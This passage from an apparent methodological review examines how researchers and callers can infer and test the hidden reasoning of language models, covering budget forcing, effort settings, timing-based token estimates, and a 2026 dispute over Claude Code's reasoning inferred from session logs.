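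Vankov and colleagues' letter makes a similar case with two examples from research comparing artificial networks with people, in which a good match on the original data concealed a large difference. Centaur is a language model designed to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. When researchers gave it a memory test, it repeated 256 digits perfectly, which people can't normally do. Brain-Score rates image-recognition networks by how closely they resemble the brain's system for recognizing objects. When researchers altered the images, they found that most of the predictions had depended on the backgrounds rather than the objects.

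The same limit applies to a broader claim in the original study. De Varda and colleagues took their results as evidence against the view that human-like thinking requires an architecture built to manipulate symbols. Vankov and colleagues reply that researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models have learned to process symbols internally. If the models have, a close match with people wouldn't count against that view.

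Some evidence suggests that people and models allocate effort differently. In Davidson's study, human response times formed a single peak, but the token counts of five of the six models did not, with many short traces and many long ones. The models may switch between two ways of answering, but one process applied to a mixture of easy and hard pairs could produce the same shape. Wang (2026) argues in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* that people and models can show the same correlation with difficulty while following opposite rules about when to stop.

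Other uses of token counts require only that models use more tokens, and people take more time, on harder cases. Davidson suggests using token counts to choose which moderation decisions a person should review. Each model chose the same post as the person less often on the fifth of pairs where it reasoned most (51% to 63% of the time, depending on the model) than on the fifth where it reasoned least (75% to 95%). A moderation team could use token counts to find likely disagreements without knowing how the model or the person reached a decision. The disagreements don't show that the models were wrong, because the task has no correct answer.

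## What happens when the effort setting or thinking budget is changed

*Medmarks*, which found that wrong answers had longer reasoning traces, also compared effort settings. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models both did better at high effort than at medium. This comparison is a better guide to whether reasoning helps than trace length is, because the models answered the same questions at both settings, so harder questions can't explain the difference.

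An experiment that changes the effort setting or thinking budget has three parts: the setting the researcher requests, the tokens the model uses, and the result, such as accuracy or a bias score. The researcher controls only the setting, and changing it shows how it affects the tokens and the result. The more interesting question is usually whether the tokens affect the result. To answer it, the researcher has to know that the setting changed the number of tokens and didn't affect the result in any other way.

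### Cutting a trace short or making it longer

The most direct method is to override the model's choice of how long to reason. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) introduced this as budget forcing. A reasoning model ends its trace by generating a special marker and then writes its answer. To impose a maximum, the software running the model counts the tokens and inserts the marker at the limit, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model then gives the best answer it has so far. To impose a minimum, the software blocks the marker if it comes too early and can insert "Wait" instead. The model continues as if it had written the word itself, which encourages it to recheck its work.

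An experiment in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) stopped a model from finishing its reasoning two, four or six times. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a way to get a reasoning trace of an exact length, in which the software keeps adding "Wait" until the trace reaches the target and then allows the end-of-reasoning marker.

In the s1 experiments, writing a token limit into the prompt did not reliably control the length of the reasoning. The researchers tried five limits, and from the smallest to the largest, the traces averaged 7,939, 7,158, 8,263, 7,108 and 7,500 tokens. When the software also ended the reasoning at the limit, the averages were 1,024, 2,048, 4,031, 5,664 and 6,330. With the prompt limits alone, a plot of accuracy against the requested limit would not have shown how accuracy changed with reasoning length.

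Budget forcing controls the length of reasoning, but adding "Wait" does more than lengthen it, because the word also suggests that something may be wrong. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced the word with a token trained for the purpose. The trained token improved accuracy more than "Wait" did where "Wait" had helped, but gave no significant gain where it had not.

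The method requires software that can edit the trace before the model generates the next token. A closed model runs on the provider's servers, and the caller receives the trace encrypted or not at all. For this reason, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested only open-weight models in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*.

Callers of closed models have weaker substitutes for budget forcing. Effort levels and thinking budgets influence the length of the reasoning but don't guarantee it. An output cap can end the reasoning, but then the caller gets no answer, whereas budget forcing still produces one. Rewording the prompt works with any model but changes the question as well as the length of the reasoning. None of these methods can force a model to continue reasoning once it is ready to stop.

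### An effort setting that barely changed the trace

Hu and Wang tested whether the match between token counts and human response times depends on effort. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort, with randomness switched off, on the 448 problems in all of de Varda and colleagues' tasks except the ARC challenge. They considered whether the match would improve with effort, stay the same, or peak at medium effort because the models reason too little at low effort and too much at high.

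Two models and six tasks make 12 combinations. For each one, Hu and Wang correlated the model's token counts with people's response times at each effort level, using logarithms of both. They then converted each correlation r with Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which makes correlations of different sizes easier to average and compare. The third column of the table converts their averages back to ordinary correlations. The last column is the correlation between the six tasks' average token counts and average response times.

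| Effort | Average z | As an ordinary correlation | Correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.570 | 0.52 | 0.893 |
| Medium | 0.567 | 0.51 | 0.887 |
| High | 0.562 | 0.51 | 0.892 |

The match was almost identical at all three levels. Hu and Wang also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if two effort levels differ with how probable they are if the levels don't. The factors were 0.41 for low against medium, 0.43 for medium against high and 0.42 for low against high, so the data were about 2.4 times as probable if effort made no difference. By convention, a factor must be below one third to count as even moderate evidence of no difference, so Hu and Wang call these results inconclusive and rely more on how close the averages are.

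The bigger problem is that the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces in four of the 12 combinations. On both kinds of arithmetic, the ratio of the average token count at high effort to the average at low effort was about 1.0 for both models, so there was little reason to expect the correlations to change. Hu and Wang themselves write that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length of the traces, but their Bayes factors include all 12 combinations.

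Formal logic and relational reasoning showed larger differences, so the setting did affect the models. Hu and Wang describe even these differences as small compared with those between tasks. But the tasks differ by a factor of about ten, so even a doubling would look modest by comparison.

Hu and Wang treat the weak effect on length as a finding. Their title calls effort a ceiling and not a dial, meaning that the setting limits how much the model may write, while training has already fixed how it divides its tokens among problems. The ceiling part doesn't fit OpenAI's description of the models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained them to support three levels, which the caller selects with words such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. Raising the level makes the average trace longer, but the card describes this as a learned response to an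 instruction, with no cut-off.

Results from another task are also evidence against the effort setting being a ceiling, which would shorten long traces and leave short ones alone. *BiasTrace* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on questions about social bias and found that its traces averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort. The median at low effort was zero, so at least half of the replies had no reasoning. A ceiling of 50 tokens, for example, would have shortened the longer traces without removing any. The same change in effort therefore had a large effect on this task but almost none on simple sums, which may already take about as few tokens as the model can use.

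The other part of Hu and Wang's claim, that training fixes how the model divides its tokens, has better support. Arthur found a similar match with human response times at low and high effort in gpt-oss-20b (correlations of 0.34 and 0.30, a difference well within chance). High effort improved accuracy on the hardest questions, so the setting clearly had an effect.

The correlation can stay the same even when trace lengths change a lot, though. If high effort doubled every trace, the correlation would not change, because doubling adds the same constant to every logarithm. The result shows that the same problems get the longest traces at each effort level, but not why. A model could keep this pattern whether it responds to difficulty or learned typical lengths in training.

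Hu and Wang's best evidence against the idea that models have just learned how much to write comes from sums that require carrying a digit. People took reliably longer over these sums when they were written in digits, but not in words. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b used significantly more tokens on carrying when sums were in digits, at all three effort levels, and the two models together showed no significant difference when sums were in words. A habit of writing more about longer questions wouldn't produce this pattern, though the smaller model didn't match it as closely.

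### When the result stays flat

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used effort settings to test whether more reasoning changes how models apply rules. Suppose an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand new shoes breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with dirty feet does the opposite. In earlier research, people who had to wait 15 seconds before judging such cases gave the text more weight than people who had to answer within four seconds.

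One study tested GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort, with 60 runs per level and eight cases in each run. Effort had no detectable effect on GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. gpt-oss-120b was more likely to say that someone had broken a rule at low effort than at medium or high. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the rule's text less weight as effort rose, with an estimated effect of 0.792 at low, 0.764 at medium and 0.691 at high, whereas people gave the text more weight when they had more time.

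Nunes and colleagues conclude that most models apply rules fluently, without needing extended deliberation. This conclusion depends on the models having deliberated more at high effort, but the analysis relates judgments only to the effort level, not to token counts. In a small follow-up with three more runs per setting, Claude Sonnet 5 returned reasoning text in only three of 24 replies at high effort.

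The researchers attribute the missing text to adaptive thinking. But Claude may have reasoned and the interface returned an empty block, which is the default on newer Claude models. Anthropic's statement that Claude almost always thinks at high effort makes this more likely. The thinking count in the usage record would have shown whether Claude reasoned. Without such counts, the flat results for GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could mean that the models reasoned longer and reached the same judgments, or that they barely reasoned at any level.

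A result can also stay flat because two effort settings are the same in practice. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on companies' data tasks, reports that medium runs as high on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low and medium both run as high on GLM 5.3 Flash, and extra-high runs as high on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. A researcher who compared medium with high effort on Kimi K3 would be running the same condition twice, and any difference would be due to chance.

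If the token count clearly rose, the levels were distinct, and the experiment was large enough to detect a useful gain, a flat result shows that the extra reasoning didn't help on those questions. It doesn't show that hidden reasoning is unnecessary, because low effort usually still includes some reasoning. Vankov and colleagues came closer to testing that when they removed gpt-oss-120b's trace entirely. Easy questions can also produce a flat result, because a model that already gets nearly all of them right at low effort has little room to improve.

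### When the result rises with effort

A rising result is easier to detect but can also mislead. In this invented example, a model answers the same questions at two effort levels:

| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 70% |
| High | 1,200 | 78% |

Dividing the gain in accuracy by the extra tokens gives

(78 − 70) / (1,200 − 400) = 0.01,

or one percentage point per 100 tokens. This is a fair description of what a customer gets by choosing high effort. It would be the effect of longer reasoning only if the reasoning was the only thing that changed.

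Changing the effort setting can affect more than the length of the reasoning. Anthropic's effort setting also applies to tool calls, so at high effort a model might run code to check its arithmetic more often. If those checks produced five of the eight points, longer reasoning would account for only three, or about 0.4 points per 100 tokens. The visible answer might also become longer and include working that helps the model avoid mistakes. If a service sent high-effort requests to a larger model, that model's ability could explain all eight points. The reasoning counts would be 400 and 1,200 in every case.

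An effort setting or thinking budget used in this way is what economists call an instrument, a variable that researchers use to change one quantity, here the amount of reasoning, and measure its effect on another. The method works only if the setting affects the result solely through the amount of reasoning, a condition called the exclusion restriction. Researchers can't verify this condition from token counts, but they can make it more plausible by removing tools, fixing the answer format and recording which model replied.

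The average gain of one point per 100 tokens may not describe any actual question either. If the whole gain came from the hardest third of the questions, accuracy would have risen by 24 points there and not at all on the rest. Arthur's results for gpt-oss-20b suggest that such unevenness is realistic, since high effort helped on the hardest third of the questions but not on the easiest. The average also doesn't predict what another 800 tokens would do.

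Argo-Bench shows how large the gains can be on tasks that involve tools. On the same 210 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's average score rose from 33.3 at low effort to 45.1 at medium, 47.6 at high and 51.8 at extra-high. GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 24.6 to 49.5. These figures are good evidence that the setting matters, but they don't isolate the contribution of hidden reasoning, because an agent at a higher setting can also run more queries or inspect more files.

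### Switching reasoning on in a test of bias

Apsel and Jones changed whether a model reasoned at all. They gave four companies' models lists of words and asked them to pair each word with one of two social groups. In one test, the model assigned career and family words to a man's or a woman's name. The score is

share of career words given to the man + share of family words given to the woman − 1,

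so 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall bias and −1 means that every choice went against it. They ran 50 rounds for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | o3 at high effort | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off | Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
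| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | The same model, told to reason step by step | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The first row compares GPT-4.1 with o3, which OpenAI trained separately, so the drop could come from differences in training rather than from o3's reasoning. Llama had no reasoning mode, so its row tests a change of prompt. Only the Claude and Gemini rows compare the same model with hidden reasoning on and off. Claude's score fell by more than two thirds, while the small drop in Gemini's was within chance.

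Claude's result is good evidence that its reasoning mode affects its answers on this task. Apsel and Jones also ran the test on neutral words with bad or good associations, such as "cause" and "restore". Reasoning did not significantly change those associations in any model. They suggest that reasoning may bring out values that developers trained into the models, since developers teach models to avoid stereotypes but have no reason to teach them anything about words like "cause". One way to test this would be to read the traces, which they leave to future work.

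They also don't use token counts, so Gemini's flat result is ambiguous in the same way as the flat results on rules. BiasTrace is less ambitious but includes all three parts of the experiment. When gpt-oss-120b went from low to medium effort, its traces grew longer and it gave fewer biased answers, most clearly in some categories, such as age.

### Asking o1-preview to take its time

In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview multiple-choice medical questions, changing only the prompt, and took the reasoning token counts from OpenAI's usage records. The prompt that encouraged longer reasoning led to significantly more reasoning tokens, and accuracy tended to be higher with it across their benchmarks. Both prompts asked for only the answer, so the model couldn't have gained by writing out its steps in the visible response, which rules out one of the alternative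 explanations in the invented example.

But the prompts differed in more than the amount of reasoning they requested. The quick prompt described an emergency and told the model that answering fast mattered more than careful analysis. The slow prompt said there was no rush and ended with "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong". The model may have used the extra tokens to reach better answers, or it may have responded to being told that a correct answer mattered.

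Nunes and colleagues' experiments on rules show that wording of this kind can change answers without any extra reasoning. Before the effort experiment, they tested older models that replied with a single token, so the amount of computation was the same whatever the prompt said about time. One prompt reminded the model that it had only four seconds to answer, and the other that it must reflect for 15 seconds. When someone had broken only the text of a rule, Gemini Pro 1.5 classified the case as a violation 54% of the time under the four-second prompt and 70% under the 15-second one. Claude 3 Opus's rate rose from 89% to 98%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no significant change.

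Those judgments had no correct answer, and it's less obvious that wording alone would improve answers to medical questions. A fairer test of o1-preview would have included two more prompts, one that stressed accuracy without asking for more time and one that asked for more time without mentioning the stakes. If accuracy had risen with the token count across all four prompts, longer reasoning would have been the simplest explanation.

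### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

*The Reasoning Tax* reports two cases in which accuracy fell at a higher effort level. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when effort rose from high to max. GPT-5.2 lost 0.5 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench between medium and extra-high. *The Reasoning Tax* suggests that once a model has reasoned enough, further tokens may introduce false alternatives or make it drift from the instructions. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 1.7-point loss is about three questions. In the paper's five other comparisons, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

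Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, found a clearer decline. They trained two open-weight models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, to reason at three lengths. The training data were three correct solutions of different lengths to each of about 1,300 mathematics problems. For the larger model, the solutions averaged 1,588 tokens at low effort, 2,536 at medium and 3,768 at high. Low effort gave the best results on grade-school problems, while medium and high effort helped more on harder ones. High effort did worse than the other two levels on easier problems despite using many more tokens.

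The way they made the training data complicates the result. They first asked another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to solve each problem with low, medium and high effort, but its solutions often didn't match the length requested. They therefore sorted the three solutions by length and labeled the longest one "high". When they had GPT-4o examine a sample of 100 problems, the longer solutions contained more rounds of reasoning with mistakes.

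This makes sense, since a model that takes a wrong turn has to write more to recover. At the high setting, the trained models may have been imitating solutions with more wrong turns. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to training on those errors. Their experiment shows that training on longer solutions can hurt performance on easy problems, but it doesn't show that a given model would do better if it stopped sooner.

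Accuracy can also fall because a long reasoning trace fills the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. Some models in Argo-Bench scored slightly lower at higher effort, by less than two points and within the margin of error. All 65 runs that exhausted the context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. These lost runs don't show whether the reasoning in them was good.

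If accuracy drops by more than chance would explain while the token count rises, and no limit cut the replies short, the drop is evidence that the hidden reasoning affects the answer, because text with no influence on the answer couldn't make it worse. A drop in accuracy is therefore more informative than a flat result, although the experimenter still has to rule out the setting's effects on tools, format and the choice of model.

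### What an empty trace leaves behind

Ma and colleagues removed the contents of the trace instead of just shortening it. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It normally writes a long trace, then a step-by-step solution and a final answer. In the condition they call NoThinking, the researchers filled in the reasoning block with a single sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and the model then went straight to its solution.

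On two benchmarks of formal mathematical proofs, NoThinking did about as well as normal reasoning with less than a third of the tokens. On the other benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics and programming, it was less accurate with one attempt per problem. The gap closed when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.

They also compared the two conditions at equal length by forcing an answer once the output reached a token limit. At 700 tokens, NoThinking scored 51.3% on a set of competition problems, against 28.9% for normal reasoning. At around 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning was ahead on a single attempt. The gap at 700 tokens is not very surprising, because the limit often interrupts normal reasoning before the model has begun its solution. It shows that a short finished solution beats an unfinished search, but it doesn't show how much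 the search helps when the model can complete it.

The paper's title is easy to misread, because the model still wrote out its reasoning steps in the solution, where the reader could see them. Training probably mattered too, since NoThinking did much better on several benchmarks than a Qwen model of the same size and design that DeepSeek hadn't trained to reason.

If accuracy holds up when a caller turns off a closed model's reasoning, the hidden reasoning may have been unnecessary, or the model may have moved its working into the visible answer, as Akimitsu saw Claude Opus models do. The output total would distinguish the two, because the visible answer would be longer if the working had moved there. A caller can prevent this by asking for only the final answer with reasoning on and off, as Nori and colleagues did. If accuracy then falls with reasoning off, and the tools and model are the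 same, the hidden reasoning was probably contributing to the answers.

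## Estimating hidden reasoning from response time

Chat products such as ChatGPT give no token counts. Some show how many seconds the model spent thinking, but otherwise a user may have to estimate hidden reasoning from the response time alone. API usage records can omit the reasoning count or wrongly give it as zero, as Google's did for gpt-oss-120b.

### From seconds to tokens

A model writes its trace before it starts the answer, so a longer trace means a longer wait. *AURAL* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, divides the wait for the first visible token into reading the prompt, reasoning, and getting from the reasoning to the answer. The last part is usually short. A caller who uses a company's servers also waits for the network and perhaps in a queue, which gives

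time to first token = network delay + queueing + prompt reading + R / v,

where R is the number of reasoning tokens and v is the generation speed in tokens per second. If the first three terms are called overhead, then

R = (time to first token − overhead) × v.

Suppose the first token arrives after 4 seconds, the overhead is 0.6 seconds and the model generates 80 tokens per second. The estimate is (4 − 0.6) × 80 = 272 reasoning tokens. If the speed could be anywhere from 60 to 120 tokens per second, the estimate ranges from 204 to 408. An error in the overhead matters most for short traces. If the overhead were really 1.6 seconds, the estimate would fall to 192, but after a wait of 40 seconds the same error would change the estimate by less than 3%.

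Comparing two replies doesn't require knowing the model's speed. If one takes 4 seconds and the other 7.4, each with 0.6 seconds of overhead, the second trace is twice as long, provided the model ran equally fast both times.

A caller can estimate the overhead by timing a reply with little or no reasoning. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, used time to first token as a measure of thinking time. On a question about a ball rolling down a ramp, GPT-5's median was 0.9 seconds at minimal effort and 22.3 seconds at high effort. If the 0.9 seconds was all overhead, the other 21.4 would correspond to about 1,700 tokens at 80 tokens per second. Waits tended to be longer on a second question, which included a picture. The model may have reasoned more or just taken longer to read the picture, and a caller can't tell which from the delay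 alone.

### Evidence that time grows with length

The formula works well when one machine runs one model. Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, built a system that answers engineers' questions about railway standards, using a small open-weight model on local hardware. They told the model to reason step by step and timed its replies to 68 questions. Response time had an almost perfect linear relationship with total output, including the reasoning, so even short answers took a long time if the reasoning was long. Prompt length had no significant relationship with response time.

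Without the step-by-step instruction, a few replies were slow despite having few tokens. Russo and colleagues attribute the delays to poor comprehension of the question or the retrieved documents. But a model does roughly the same amount of computation per token whether or not it has understood the question, so a cause elsewhere in the system seems more likely.

Other tests on models with countable output gave similar results. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) found that time was almost linear in output length for three models and did not differ noticeably between prompts of 150 and 250 tokens. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) also reports that time is almost proportional to length, but that generation slows as the context grows, so v may fall during a long trace.

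### What breaks the estimate

Commercial servers handle many requests at once, a practice called batching. This raises the server's total output but slows each reply. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured the effect by sending an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, bursts of 8 or 56 simultaneous requests on a single graphics processor. These are the averages for replies with reasoning:

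| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, hidden or visible | 1.95 s | 9.33 s |
| Speed of each reply | 35.8 tokens/s | 17.4 tokens/s |
| Length, including reasoning | 1,359 tokens | 1,430 tokens |
| Time from sending to complete reply | 39.2 s | 86.7 s |

A caller who had measured the overhead and speed with 8 requests, and then timed a reply with 56, would estimate

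(86.7 − 1.95) × 35.8 ≈ 3,030 tokens,

more than twice the true average. Subtracting the extra queueing time wouldn't fix this, because slower generation caused about 38 of the 48 extra seconds.

Response time depends partly on the load on a company's servers, which a caller can't see. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) sent requests to three companies' APIs every hour and found that response times varied widely, with occasional outliers. Customers can also pay for faster responses. When Barazandeh and colleagues bought Anthropic's accelerated output for Claude Opus 5.5, the median response time fell from 4.68 to 2.08 seconds. The price per token doubled and the average cost per call rose by a factor of 2.06, so the number of tokens hardly changed. Someone who didn't know about the faster service and judged by time alone would think the model had cut its reasoning by more than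 half.

Generation speed can also depend on what the model is writing. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, keeping the ones it accepts. The large model accepts more of the draft when the text is predictable, such as a restatement of the question. A long, repetitive trace can therefore take less time than a shorter, less predictable one.

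Some services route easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, which can change both R and v. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, the reasoning model QwQ-32B generated each token faster than the larger Qwen2.5-72B but took longer to reply because it wrote more. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) found that formulas could predict response time accurately on a small processor, but the speeds in them differed by model, so a user who doesn't know which model replied doesn't know which speed to use.

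If a service runs several traces in parallel, the wait depends on the longest trace, not their total length. Five traces of 2,000 tokens, each generated at 80 tokens per second, finish in 25 seconds, the same as one. The timing formula would give 2,000 tokens, a fifth of the 10,000 generated.

Tool calls add response time that isn't spent generating tokens. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of agents that look up financial data, turning on reasoning raised the median response time of OpenAI's agent from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds, while token use rose by no more than 20% for any company's model. OpenAI's agent used about 28,000 tokens per question, too many to generate in ten seconds, so most of them were probably text that it read. At 80 tokens per second, generating text for the extra 21.3 seconds would add about 1,700 tokens, only 6% of the total. The small rise in token use is therefore consistent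 with the extra time going into reasoning, searches or both.

Writing a reasoning summary can also delay the answer, and some models show text before they finish reasoning. *When to Think, When to Speak* (2026) trains models to alternate between hidden reasoning and visible text. With such a model, the time to the first visible token includes only the first stretch of reasoning, so a caller would have to time the later pauses too.

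### Timing against reported counts on a closed model

Barazandeh and colleagues also recorded response times and thinking token counts for Claude Haiku 5.5, a closed model. They gave it 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions about whether to accept or reject a sample, once with thinking off and once with adaptive thinking at low effort. They timed each call from sending the request to receiving the whole reply. The visible answer was one short line, so this time is close to the time to first token.

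With adaptive thinking, the rank correlation between response time and thinking tokens was 0.89, and it was 0.92 in a repeat with 300 new decisions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the replies by time and by tokens gives the same order. These figures partly reflect the gap between replies with no thinking, which made up 45% of the first set, and replies with some. They don't show how well time would rank two replies that both had long traces.

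Replies took an average of 1.11 seconds with thinking off and 2.96 seconds with adaptive thinking, which used an average of 160 thinking tokens. If thinking caused the whole 1.85-second difference, Claude generated about 160 / 1.85 ≈ 86 tokens per second. The true speed may have been higher, because the requests with thinking also asked for a summary, which could have taken some of the extra time.

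Response time was a good indicator of whether Claude had thought at all. Of the 543 adaptive replies that arrived within 2.1 seconds, 522 had no thinking tokens, and only 18 replies without thinking arrived later. A rule that treated replies within 2.1 seconds as having no reasoning and later replies as having some would have been right for about 97% of the 1,200 replies.

A single slow reply is still weak evidence of reasoning. With thinking off, 17 of 1,200 replies took more than 4 seconds. At 86 tokens per second, each would look like it included a trace of about 250 tokens or more, although the model had produced none. The researchers sent the requests one at a time from the same program, so conditions were better than most users could expect.

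The result also depends on when timing starts. In another experiment, the researchers started timing when the simulated measurement became available. Their program then spent a median of 4.6 seconds preparing the request and spacing it out from earlier ones. With thinking off, 96.5% of the replies missed a 2.1-second deadline, though about 99% would have met it if timing had started when the program called Anthropic. If an application logs only its total response time, an estimate of reasoning based on that time would include this kind of delay.

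### Slower wrong answers on a surgery exam

Nguyen, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, gave six products 1,766 multiple-choice questions on oral and maxillofacial surgery. They report that o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on questions it got wrong and 2.0 seconds on those it got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the deep-reasoning version of Microsoft Copilot were also slower on wrong answers, while GPT-4o, which doesn't write a hidden trace, took 0.2 seconds either way. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when a reasoning model's early attempts fail, it reasons for longer to find another path.

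But they sent ten questions in each request, asked for a table of answers without explanations, and recorded only the response time for the whole batch. They don't explain how they got a time for each question, but they most likely divided the batch time by ten. A time of 0.2 seconds is implausibly fast for a complete API reply, but plausible as a tenth of a two-second reply. The longest time for o3 was also 15.5 seconds for both right and wrong answers, as one would expect if they came from the same batches.

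If so, every question in a batch has the same time, and the comparison can't show which questions took longer. Suppose o3 spends 20 seconds on one batch and gets all ten questions right, then spends 30 seconds on another and gets four wrong. Dividing by ten gives 2 seconds per question in the first batch and 3 in the second. The median is then 3 seconds for wrong answers and 2 for right ones, even if o3 spent the extra ten seconds on a question it got right.

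Batches with more errors may still have taken longer, although harder questions could explain that without any failed search. The statistical test treats 1,766 timings as independent when they come from about 177 batches, so the reported significance is probably overstated. Asking for only a table was a good choice because it kept differences in visible answer length from affecting the timings.

### When timing adds to a reported count

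If a provider reports an accurate count of reasoning tokens and the model wrote a single trace, response time is a noisier measure of the trace's length. Server load can make two traces of equal length take different times, and that difference is unrelated to the reasoning.

Timing is more useful for checking a reported token count. Dividing the count by the response time, minus overhead, gives how fast the model would have had to generate tokens. An implausibly high speed suggests that the count is inflated, as it did for GPT-5.6's output totals. Timing can also show that a model reasoned despite a reported count of zero, since a trace of several hundred words takes seconds to generate.

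Response time would be much less effective at catching a careful cheat. A bill padded by 20% on every call would look the same as a server that runs 20% faster. If the provider has the model generate useless text to pad the trace, the extra tokens take time to produce and the speed looks normal. A provider could also delay replies to match an inflated count. At best, response time sets an upper limit on a plausible count.

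The same division can reveal parallel work, which the token count alone can't. Suppose a service reports 24,000 reasoning tokens and the reply takes 50 seconds after subtracting overhead, which is 480 tokens per second. If the model normally generates 80 tokens per second, the service must have run at least six traces in parallel. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, published both run times and token totals for o3, so outsiders could attempt this calculation.

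This conclusion assumes that the normal speed is right. Faster hardware or a miscounted total would also produce a high figure. A caller can rule out some of these explanations by sending the same prompt to the same model in its ordinary mode at about the same time. If the ordinary mode still runs at 80 tokens per second and its token counts look correct, parallel traces are the most likely explanation for 480 tokens per second.

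## Public disputes over hidden reasoning inferred from metadata

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accused the company of cutting back on reasoning that they could no longer see. The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as writing that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) reports that she filed the complaint on GitHub on 2 April. Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had become worse, but attributed the decline to causes other than the one most suspected.

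The complaint relied on session logs, files on the user's computer in which Claude Code records each prompt, file read, edit and thinking block. The analysis, which Claude wrote and benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 of benvanik's session files from 30 January to 1 April.

### What the logs showed

Until 4 March, all the thinking blocks in the logs had readable text. Anthropic then hid the text in stages. It was missing from 1.5% of blocks on 5 March, 58% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March. The hidden blocks still had their encrypted signatures. Signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971 in the 7,146 blocks that had both, so the analysis used signature length as a proxy for reasoning length.

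Wherever the analysis lists both figures, its estimate of reasoning length is about 0.378 times the signature length, so a 1,464-character signature corresponds to 553 characters of reasoning. By this measure, the median thinking block shrank by 67% between early and late February, before Anthropic had hidden any reasoning.

The analysis set this proxy beside several measures of how Claude worked:

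| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar | 24 Mar to 1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| Self-corrections such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

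These are direct counts, and they all got worse. But benvanik also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. About a quarter of the requests in March came from sub-agents, copies of the agent that do research or review code for the main one. If a sub-agent reads a file and the main agent edits it, the logs could show an edit without a prior read even though Claude had read the file.

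benvanik also wrote a script that blocked Claude from stopping when its reply contained phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?". It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because he added each phrase in response to a particular incident, so the script apparently didn't exist during the good period and couldn't have fired then.

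The usage figures list 5,608 prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so much of February's traffic must be missing. The analysis uses the February count to estimate that worse answers multiplied the number of requests in March by 8 to 16, beyond what the extra sessions would explain.

### What the length of a signature measures

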